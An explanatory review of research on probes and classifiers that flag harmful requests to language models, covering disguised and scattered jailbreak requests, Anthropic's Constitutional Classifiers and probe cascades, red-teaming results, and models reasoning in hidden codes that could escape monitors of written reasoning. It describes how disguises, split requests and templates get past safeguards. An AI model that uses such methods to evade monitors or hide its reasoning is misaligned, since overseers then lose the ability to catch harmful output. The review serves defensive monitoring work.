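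The model did not refuse immediately after writing "BOMB". At that token, the researchers found two features plausibly related to harmful requests or refusals, active at only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels for the direct request. The features for making a bomb became active a few tokens later, when the model restated the request in its own words, and reached about 80% of their level for the direct request. Even then, the model had only about a 5% chance of starting to refuse. It went on to name ingredients, then refused when features for harmful requests combined with features that mark a new sentence.

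The researchers suspected that the model had recognised the subject of the request but had not connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making a bomb at the token "BOMB", at ten times its later strength. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the chance of refusal to at most 6% at any strength they tried. The model therefore failed because attention had not combined two parts that were both in the text, a problem like detecting "A and B".

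An attribution graph doesn't show why attention moves information from one token to another. When the researchers turned off the new-sentence features but kept the attention weights fixed, the model mostly refused directly, but when they let the weights change, it continued to comply. The timing of the refusal therefore depended on something in the attention layers that the graph doesn't show. The case also involves a single prompt, and small changes to its wording could produce an earlier refusal.

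### The same word, spelled out

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described a related prompt that gave the letters of the word directly, so the model didn't have to extract them from other words. This time the model assembled the word internally. Features for "bomb" activated features for harmful requests, and the model refused at once.

The features for making a bomb seemed to play no part in this refusal, so Chen and Lindsey changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb, which is harmless. The model still refused, and replied as though the user wanted to build one. It answered the same question in full when the word was hidden in the original way.

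Chen and Lindsey suggest that the spelled-out word may resemble attacks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this and present the result as preliminary. If they are right, a probe's signal on disguised text may come partly from the disguise itself. Harmless text in the same disguise would then cause false alarms, which is also the worry about the CIFR probe.

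### Does a probe see whatever the model understands?

He and colleagues' results support the narrow claim that a probe trained on ordinary text can detect coded harm only after the model has decoded it. The information is in the activations before then, but a probe would itself have to decode the text to use it.

Such a probe can work only if the model decodes the text, and even then it may fail. The CIFR models could answer harmful questions in code, but the probe trained on plain text still had trouble detecting those questions. A different problem in the hidden-word case is that the model's output is poor evidence of what it has understood. According to the graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a word before it had represented that word as a whole. It then represented the subject of the request for several tokens before it represented the request as one for dangerous instructions.

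"Understanding" therefore covers several steps, and a probe trained to detect one step can miss content that has reached only a different one. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that when words were split, the topic of a harmful request remained readable after much of the refusal signal had disappeared.

The Anthropic researchers did not run a safety probe on the hidden-word exchange, so it isn't certain that one would have missed the harm at first. A few features related to harm were weakly active before the model wrote anything. One responded to requests to make weapons but also other things, and two others were about 2% as active as they were for the direct request. A linear probe can add up many weak signals like these, but it is unknown whether the total would be distinguishable from the background in harmless puzzles.

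The order of events shows that a monitor should score the reply as well as the prompt. A probe would have had little signal from the prompt alone, but a much stronger one once the model restated the request, before it named the first ingredient. By stopping the reply there, the monitor could have acted before the model refused. A text classifier reading the reply could have done the same, because the word was by then in plain text. A probe has a greater advantage over a text classifier when the reply is also in code.

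Newer models may behave differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they can do much more without writing down intermediate steps. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this with mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better training on text and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to work without written steps.

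A model of this kind might assemble a hidden word before writing it, in which case a probe could detect the word earlier and the model might refuse sooner. The same trend is bad for monitors that rely on written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Codes that the model develops itself

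People designed every code described so far as a way of writing ordinary language. A model might also develop a code for its own reasoning, for example if training rewarded correct answers without requiring readable steps. Neither He and colleagues' experiment nor the hidden-word study covers this.

The closest evidence comes from Fang and Marks (2025), *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in a simple letter code and its answers in English. They gave it 50 questions that required intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that question, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the 50 questions correctly.

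Fang and Marks used the logit lens to see what the model represented while it wrote in code. This method treats an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last layer, which shows the token the activation most resembles. In the later middle layers, that token was often the English translation of the coded word the model was writing. The translations were most accurate around layer 58. A smaller language model could then turn the resulting list of words into readable paragraphs that recovered much of the original reasoning, without any information about the code.

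Fang and Marks also built simple probes from plain text. For "Sally Ride", they recorded the activation at the end of the name and subtracted the average for random words to get a direction. They then measured the similarity between this direction and each activation in the coded reasoning. It peaked where the model was writing about Sally Ride in code, most clearly around layer 20. This is good evidence that a probe can locate a coded concept at particular tokens, although detecting a named person is simpler than detecting harmful intent.

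The training method may have made the code unusually easy to read. Fang and Marks translated the original model's English reasoning into code and trained the model to reproduce the coded version, which changed the model only slightly. The easiest way to learn this may have been to keep reasoning in English internally and convert the words at the end. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples, could be more complex and might not correspond to English words. There would then be no particular reason to expect a probe trained on plain text to work.

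It's also hard to know in advance which models could reason in a hidden code. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani et al., 2026) looks for a test of that ability, because a model that has it could undermine monitoring of written reasoning.

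## Probes that read only the last token

Many probes read a single activation, at the last token of the prompt, rather than scoring every token. The refusal probe that Wolf and colleagues tested on split words and the CIFR probe for coded text both worked this way.

### Why one position might be enough

In a chat system, the last token of a prompt is usually the same marker every time, placed where the model's reply begins. Any difference between two prompts in the activation at that token must therefore have come through attention. The model also uses this activation to predict the first token of its reply, so anything that affects whether it answers or refuses should be represented there.

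In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues treat the last token's activation as a compact summary of the prompt. This works for prompts of any length and avoids the need to choose a pooling rule. They trained a small probe on this activation at each layer of seven open-weight models, then combined a few complementary layers into one detector. The detector's accuracy stayed above 94% under attacks that pushed ordinary moderation tools below 70%.

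Reading only one token also saves compute, but the saving is small compared with the compute the model itself uses. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean-pooled linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8 million operations for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, while the model needs about 140 trillion. The saving matters more during training, when researchers can store one vector per text instead of a thousand.

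*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared token positions by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the last token scored 86.3, the mean over all tokens 84.1 and the first token 80.6. The last token also scored highest on two other models. The first token's activation can't reflect anything that follows it, so its 80.6 must come from opening words or from the make-up of the test set. The information that attention gathers from later tokens therefore adds only six or seven points, depending on the model.

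The last position is also easy to move away from the request. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of disguised harmful prompts lowered the score from 86.3 to 81.5.

### Harmful requests in disguise

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, examines what such probes miss. Its probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe at the last prompt token determines whether a second component, which can make the model refuse, is switched on. If the probe misses a harmful request, the second component never runs.

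Doda used SafeSwitch's probe for one model and trained similar probes for two others. All the probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested them on held-out harmful requests, the same requests wrapped in templates meant to get past the models' safety training, and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The table gives the share of each that the probes flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
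|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised harmful | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless but sensitive | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes missed 250, 118 and 328 of the 900 disguised prompts. The same probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar subjects weren't the cause. Lowering the threshold isn't a good remedy, because the probes already flagged many of the harmless prompts. Those prompts are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so a deployed probe's false-positive rate would probably be lower than in the table, but perhaps still too high for refusing requests outright.

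### Directions the probe doesn't read

A SafeSwitch probe first multiplies the activation by a matrix W, which in Doda's main tests has 64 rows, and then classifies the 64 results. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. If two prompts differ only in a direction at right angles to all 64 rows, the probe gives them the same score. Doda measured how much of a direction d the probe can detect:

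E_W(d) = ‖Π_W d‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Π_W d is the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W. A value of 1 means the probe can detect the whole difference, and 0 means it can detect none of it.

The direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one scored between 9.0% and 12.6%, depending on the model. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed prompt scored between 2.4% and 3.5%. The probe therefore could not use more than 96% of what distinguished the missed prompts, but it also could not use about 90% of the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama, a random direction would score about 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The missed prompts scored about twice that, and the plain harmful ones nearly six times that.

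Doda also compared the disguised prompts that the probe caught with those it missed. In the space the probe reads, the difference between these groups pointed in a similar direction to the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts (cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78). The probe seems to catch disguised requests when their last-token activations still resemble those of plain harmful requests.

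Widening the probe from 64 to 1,024 rows gives it access to more directions, but did not reliably improve recall on disguised prompts. Recall rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. This is probably because the training set contained only plain prompts, so the probe could not learn which of the extra directions matter in disguised ones.

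The analysis can't show that the unread directions represent harm. It compares harmful requests inside elaborate templates with harmless prompts that have no template, so some of the difference may come from the templates. Harmless requests in the same templates would have separated the effect of harm from the effect of the templates, but Doda's tests didn't include any.

### Evidence at earlier tokens

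Doda next ran the same probes, without retraining, at every token of the missed prompts. Doda could locate the original request word for word inside the template in 279 of the 696 missed prompts across the three models. In all 279, the probe's score crossed the alarm threshold somewhere within the request. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 on Llama, 0.998 on Mistral and 0.946 on OLMo3, but the score at the last token averaged 0.174, 0.168 and 0.121. With plain harmful prompts, the score stayed high to the end.

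Taking the probe's maximum score over all tokens flagged every disguised prompt, but it also flagged every harmless prompt on a sensitive subject. On Llama, the highest score in those harmless prompts also averaged 0.998. A high score from this probe partway through a prompt is therefore almost no evidence of harm, and the 279 detections are much weaker evidence than they first appear that the harm was visible earlier.

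The fault may lie in the probe's training. Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens, and activations elsewhere in a prompt have different typical values. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar problem with probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Directions fitted at the last token did worse in every comparison when applied to all tokens with maximum pooling. As the paper notes, this shows that such a direction doesn't transfer to other positions. A probe trained on all positions might do better.

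A second method provides better evidence that the missed prompts contained a usable signal. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states (two in this case), each with its own typical values. For a prompt with compressed activations z₁ to z_T, the score is

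s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

The score is higher when the model of harmful prompts fits the sequence better. This method caught 652 of the 696 disguised prompts that the last-token probes missed. It flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless sensitive prompts, while the original probes flagged 23% to 36%.

The method simultaneously changes the positions, the directions and the rule for combining them, so it's unclear which change mattered. It might also be reacting partly to the templates, the same concern as with the CIFR probe and coded text. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use.

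### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of six reading rules, so they did not have to transfer a probe between positions. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic texts, mostly 20 to 200 words long, and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which a model used tools.

Two of the rules are weighted averages. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. An attention probe learns the weights separately, using one vector q to decide how much each token counts and another, v, to score it:

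score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

A token can therefore score high and still have little effect on the probe's output. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, generally in that order, with small gaps between them. On the final test collections, though, softmax was slightly ahead of attention, which had an average AUROC of 0.916. The maximum and the highest average over 40 tokens generally came next. They nearly matched the top three on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes, but that set had only 86 items. Reading only the last token worked poorly throughout.

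McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since only the three best rules use every token. But the last token's activation also depends on every earlier token, so the model could have gathered information about the stakes there. Any such information was evidently not in a form that a linear probe could use well at the layer they read.

One reason may be that the stakes of a conversation have little effect on the next word, whereas a model trained to refuse harmful requests has to determine whether to refuse before it starts its reply. Many of the synthetic texts were also statements or replies rather than prompts, so their last tokens didn't come just before a reply.

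The successful probes did more than count alarming words. A classifier based on word frequencies did far worse than the attention probe, which suggests that individual activations already contained useful context. But dilution was still a problem even when a probe read every token. The attention probe could give a request for help harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

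### Reasoning models

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probes read the prompt and the reasoning, and predicted whether the final answer would be harmful. The last-token probe had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for maximum pooling.

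The paper's earlier version reported that average pooling performed near chance, but a revision in November 2026 traced that result to rounding. The classifier compared two scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, but its number format could represent only values 8 or 16 apart at that size. Scores of 2,003 and 2,001, for example, would both become 2,000. With a more precise format, the difference between the scores reappeared.

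The average-pooling and last-token probes were the same type of classifier, so the 19-point gap between them is good evidence that reading one position loses information. The maximum-pooling result is harder to compare because that probe was a different, more flexible network.

At each layer it read, the network converted every token's activation into 256 numbers, kept the highest value of each number across the text, and only then combined those values into a score. Suppose one of the numbers responds to A and another to B. Their highest values can come from different tokens, so a weighted sum of them can detect "A and B" even if the monitored model never combined the two, which maximum pooling of ordinary token scores can't do.

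Chrabaszcz and colleagues also recorded how this probe's output changed from token to token, and trained a second classifier on features of that curve, such as its trend, volatility and final level. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe had an AUROC below 70%, the second classifier scored 21.7 points higher on average. It did better than the original probe in 89 of the 112 combinations, but significantly worse in 14.

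The curve helped little with the cases that a monitor of written reasoning would be most likely to miss. Among 508 harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, the original probe caught 38.4% at a 5% false-positive rate and the second classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* and Chrabaszcz and colleagues both used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, but probing the last token worked best in one study and worst in the other. This is partly because the labels differed. The first study's probe judged a prompt that the model had just finished reading, while the second study's probe had to predict an answer that the model had not yet written.

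The token position also differed. The end of a prompt always comes just before the reply, while a probe following a model's reasoning token by token reads at all kinds of words and punctuation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the last-token probe's output was unstable when it followed reasoning this way. Their training method may have made this worse, because some training texts ended with a fixed phrase asking for a verdict on the content. A last-token probe could have learned patterns specific to that phrase, which would not appear in the models' own reasoning.

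The length of the text and the location of the evidence also matter. Attention has little information to gather from a short, plain request, where the whole text is about the same thing. A disguised request may have many tokens of role play or instructions after it, and reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. In the reasoning study, the probe predicted harm better as it read a larger share of the reasoning, but improved little after about 1,000 tokens. Averaging over tokens suits evidence that runs through much of a text, but it has other problems on very long inputs.

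The three results for maximum pooling come from different procedures. Doda applied a last-token probe to token positions it was not trained on. McKenzie and colleagues trained a linear probe with maximum pooling from the start, but for a target that depends on broad context. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network that could collect different evidence from different tokens. Doda's poor result is therefore no reason to reject the method Chrabaszcz and colleagues used.

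### Not combined, or not read

When a last-token probe misses harm, the model may never have combined the evidence, or it may have combined it at a position or in a direction that the probe doesn't read.

The high-stakes and reasoning studies both favour the second explanation, at least on position. With the same model and a similar classifier, averaging over all tokens worked where using only the last token did not, so the other tokens must have contained usable evidence. This doesn't show that the model had combined all of that evidence anywhere, because an average can succeed by adding up many partial clues.

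Doda's results also favour the second explanation, but less firmly. In the prompts where the request could be located, it was intact, so the model didn't have to assemble it from distant pieces. The model may still have failed to connect the request to the surrounding role play or instructions, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "BOMB" without connecting it to the request for instructions. The subspace analysis and the token scores suggest that the probe missed a signal by not reading the right direction or position, respectively, but both have the weaknesses described above. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the signal could also be in a layer the probe doesn't read. In their tests, signals of harm at the last token were often clear in the middle layers and weaker in later ones.

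None of these studies demonstrates the first explanation, and a failed probe alone could hardly do so, since a different layer or direction might have worked. He and colleagues' experiment with codes comes closest. Their probes read every token and every layer, but did little better than guessing until the model had learned the code.

For disguised prompts, a more direct test would be to train new last-token probes on harmful and harmless requests that share the same templates. If a new probe worked on templates it had not seen in training, the evidence was already at the last token, in a direction the old probe didn't read. If it failed while similar probes at earlier tokens succeeded, the more likely explanation would be that the model had not carried the evidence forward in a usable form.

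## Requests scattered through a conversation: Anthropic's classifiers

The parts of a harmful request may be far apart in a prompt, or the prompt and the reply may each look harmless unless read together. Anthropic ran into both problems with its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Two classifiers that each read half

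The first system used two language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an input classifier that read the whole prompt and judged it once, and an output classifier that read only the reply. At every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, so the system could stop the model partway through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

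Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that attackers could get past both classifiers by splitting harmful content across harmless-looking parts of a prompt, or between the prompt and the reply. The output classifier checked replies without the prompt, so better training could not have supplied the context it needed when a reply's meaning depended on the prompt. The input classifier received all the pieces when they were in the prompt, but failed to connect them.

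Disguises of this kind also make the model less useful to an attacker. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

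Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a single language model that evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt. It first classifies the prompt alone. As the guarded model writes its reply, the classifier processes the new tokens in batches and updates its classification. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't process the prompt again for each batch.

Scattered pieces of a request often become visible once the reply begins, because the guarded model has to put them together to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues noticed that the reassembled text often resembled the codes that their input classifiers had learned to block. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the hidden-word prompt, a clear signal of the subject appeared only after the model had restated the request.

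The researchers reused an ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran it on the input followed by the reply. They then paid outsiders to attack the old and new systems, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers had to find one method that worked on eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

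The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

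These numbers are too small to show whether the exchange classifier is harder to break. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems had been equally easy to break, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. That calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is, since one skilled attacker may find several.

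The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first case and Claude Opus 4 in the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier research found that the strength of the whole system depends mainly on its classifiers. The size of the output classifier may matter more. The old one was a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the new system checked replies with a more capable model as well as more context. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two improvements.

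### Moving averages and suffix probes

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Anthropic researchers had already looked for monitors that needed less compute. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on prompts about biological weapons. Besides the mean-pooled probe, which did badly, they tried two alternatives.

One was an exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token:

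e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_{t−1}

Here s_t is the probe's score at token *t*, and α sets how quickly old scores fade. The monitor uses the highest value of e_t in the prompt. With α at 0.5, the value that worked best in early trials, the latest five tokens make up about 97% of the average's weight. A short dangerous passage anywhere in a long prompt can therefore raise the average, but its effect fades almost immediately.

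The other was a suffix probe. The researchers added a fixed instruction after the prompt, asking the model whether the text contained harmful biological information, and trained a probe on the activation at the last added token. Like other last-token probes, it always reads the same position. But evidence of harm now bears directly on the model's next word, which makes it useful for attention to gather that evidence there.

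Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test set combined about 4,000 disguised questions with 2,500 prompts from earlier red-teaming. They measured recall at logarithmically spaced false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which gives low rates more weight than an ordinary AUROC does.

The two probes performed about equally well, with results between those of a separate classifier using 2% as much compute as the guarded model and one using 9%. The researchers put the suffix probe's compute at about 3% of the guarded model's, because the model has to process the added instruction, and the moving-average probe's at about 0.1%. They give these figures only as illustrations, since the true ones are confidential.

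The suffix can draw on the entire prompt, while the moving average covers only a few tokens, so the tie means that either the evidence in these test prompts was concentrated in short passages or the model had already combined it in the activations that the ordinary probe read. The study doesn't show which of these happened. It also covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how either probe would respond when a model starts to reassemble scattered pieces in its reply.

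### Labels for exchanges, scores for tokens

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted a probe that could follow a reply as the model wrote it. The probe had to score every token, but each label in their training data applied to a whole exchange and didn't show where the harm began. They made two changes to ordinary probe training.

The first change was to average the logits over a sliding window:

z̄_t = (1/M)·(z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})

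Here z_t is the probe's logit at token *t* and M is the number of tokens in the window, which they set to 16. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated spikes, such as the one caused by the stray word in the earlier example.

The second change was to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss for one position, ℓ, is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probability of harm that the probe gives. An ordinary probe would minimise the plain average of ℓ over all positions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

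L = Σ_t w_t·ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, σ is the logistic function, and both sums run over the positions with a full window behind them. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's averaged logit is highest. A very low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the position with the highest averaged logit, while a very high τ weights all positions almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

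The weighting corrects a problem with exchanges that begin identically. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. The activations in that paragraph are identical, but the labels are opposite. With a plain average, training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the paragraph, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. With the weighted loss, the probe can give the paragraph a low score in both exchanges with almost no penalty, because positions with low logits have little weight.

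The two losses treat the same scores differently. In a simplified example, each exchange has 100 scored positions, each with a logit of either −4 or +4. The example omits the smoothing that would make the change between these values gradual.

| Exchange | Positions at −4 | Positions at +4 | Plain average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 99 | 1 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

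In the harmful exchange, the plain average penalises the probe heavily for the 90 low scores, even if they belong to a harmless opening. The weighted loss is close to zero because the probe gives high scores at ten positions, which are enough to justify the label. In the harmless exchange, the single high score barely raises the plain average but greatly increases the weighted loss. This suits a system that stops a reply at the first flag.

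The weights resemble those in the softmax pooling that McKenzie et al. tested, but they apply to the errors during training instead of the token scores, so the probe still scores each position separately. He et al. later replaced this loss with their multi-window rule, and Alfano et al. adapted it to labelled chunks of long sessions.

In deployment, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, so it stores one number for each conversation in progress instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers didn't try training with the moving average, because the window already worked well.

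### What each change contributed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained versions of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the changes. They tested the versions on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training. For a fair comparison, they set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

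The probe trained without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one improved it, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than two losses that the original *Constitutional Classifiers* proposed, both of which use the highest score so far. Training on a maximum can be difficult because only the highest-scoring token affects how the probe's weights change.

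Results improved as the window grew from one token to about 16, then got worse beyond that. This fits the trade-off in the earlier worked example, where a short window is vulnerable to stray words and a long one dilutes a burst. The best length probably depends on the attacks in the test set.

About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe when it could use all layers. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The real success rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it only after part of the reply had appeared. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that doesn't show up when the threshold is set on ordinary conversations.

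The probe and the Haiku classifier made different mistakes. Their rankings of the attacks agreed less closely than those of the two separate classifiers, and averaging the probe's logits with the Haiku classifier's blocked more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test set, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for this pair.

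### The cascade

A cascade can tolerate the probe's extra false alarms, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a cascade for each exchange as

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. The designers also have to choose which exchanges to pass on. McKenzie and colleagues sent the ones with scores nearest the median, where their probe was least certain, while both Anthropic studies send the ones that score above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues at Google also use probes in a cascade.

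Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore needed about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute required to run the second stage on everything. They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to little more than 5.5%, which accounts for the roughly eightfold saving they report.

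In the final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the reply. When its score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The table compares the four systems that the researchers tested. It gives compute as a share of what the two original classifiers needed.

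| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. The cascade and the probe account for only part of that reduction. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier to about a third of what the original exchange classifier used.

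The refusal rates also need to be compared with care. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from its first system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that version, and slightly more than either of the two systems before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results, while the other rates come from each system's first week in use.

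The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. This test was probably harder for the system to pass than the earlier ones in some respects, since the researchers raised the rewards and gave the attackers sample questions with marking schemes. They also replaced four of the eight questions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with those from the earlier tests.

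Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they had been no harder to break than the old system, they would have done at least this well between 4% and 5% of the time. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone that reading the whole exchange helps, although these systems also had newer classifiers. A paid contest can also miss weaknesses. With a lot of effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two exchange classifiers.

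Developers can also choose to give up low refusal rates. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, larger than in any earlier release, and describes the classifiers as one of several layers of protection. With this margin, an attack that gets slightly past the threshold should reach only low-risk requests.

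### What joins the distant pieces

The sliding window can't connect pieces of a request that are far apart, which is also why it missed the scattered pieces in the earlier worked example. Smoothing makes the probe's scores steadier but doesn't help it detect that two harmless passages belong together.

The weighted loss doesn't connect the pieces of a request either. It can teach the probe to respond to tokens where the guarded model has represented the complete request, but the model's attention must already have combined the pieces there. This could happen at the second half of the request, or later, when the model starts to write its answer.

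The second-stage classifier is also a language model with its own attention, so it can connect the pieces even if the guarded model hasn't. But it reads only what the probe passes on, so it can't catch a request that never raises the probe's score enough. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this weakness in cascades, since an attacker may need to evade only the weaker stage.

The low first threshold reduces the danger. The probe passes on about 110 times as much traffic as the final system refuses, so an incomplete or uncertain representation of the request in the guarded model may be enough to trigger it. The classifier can then examine the exchange more carefully. The probe also checks every token of the reply, so it can still flag the exchange if the model hasn't connected the pieces by the end of the prompt.

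It is unknown how often each of these happens, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report results for their whole collection of attacks and don't separate out scattered requests. The success of short windows suggests that harm usually appears as a run of suspicious tokens. We would expect such runs if the guarded model combines the pieces and then writes about the result, but we would expect them just as much if most of the attacks simply led to replies with an openly harmful passage.

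The evidence is mixed for Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool than other safeguards because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model that the attacker is already trying to manipulate. Wolf and colleagues found that unusual token splits alone could hide most harmful prompts from a refusal probe, although their probe read a single token of a much smaller model. Red-teaming of the final system tested the probe and the classifier together, so it doesn't show how strong the probe is alone.

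### Pieces in separate messages

A user can also spread a request over several messages. Within one conversation, the model can still attend to the earlier messages, but it may answer one harmless-looking part at a time and never put everything together in a single reply. The answers may be harmful only when combined.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this with monitors that read text. They used 582 harmful goals, each split into 3 to 13 requests to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The monitors that evaluated the agent's actions separated harmful sessions from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

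The monitors did much worse at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent had first committed itself to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the goal. All the monitors they tested did poorly, even though this interval was typically about ten messages long. A monitor with a high AUROC for whole sessions can therefore still raise alarms too late to prevent harm, or so early that they interrupt harmless work.

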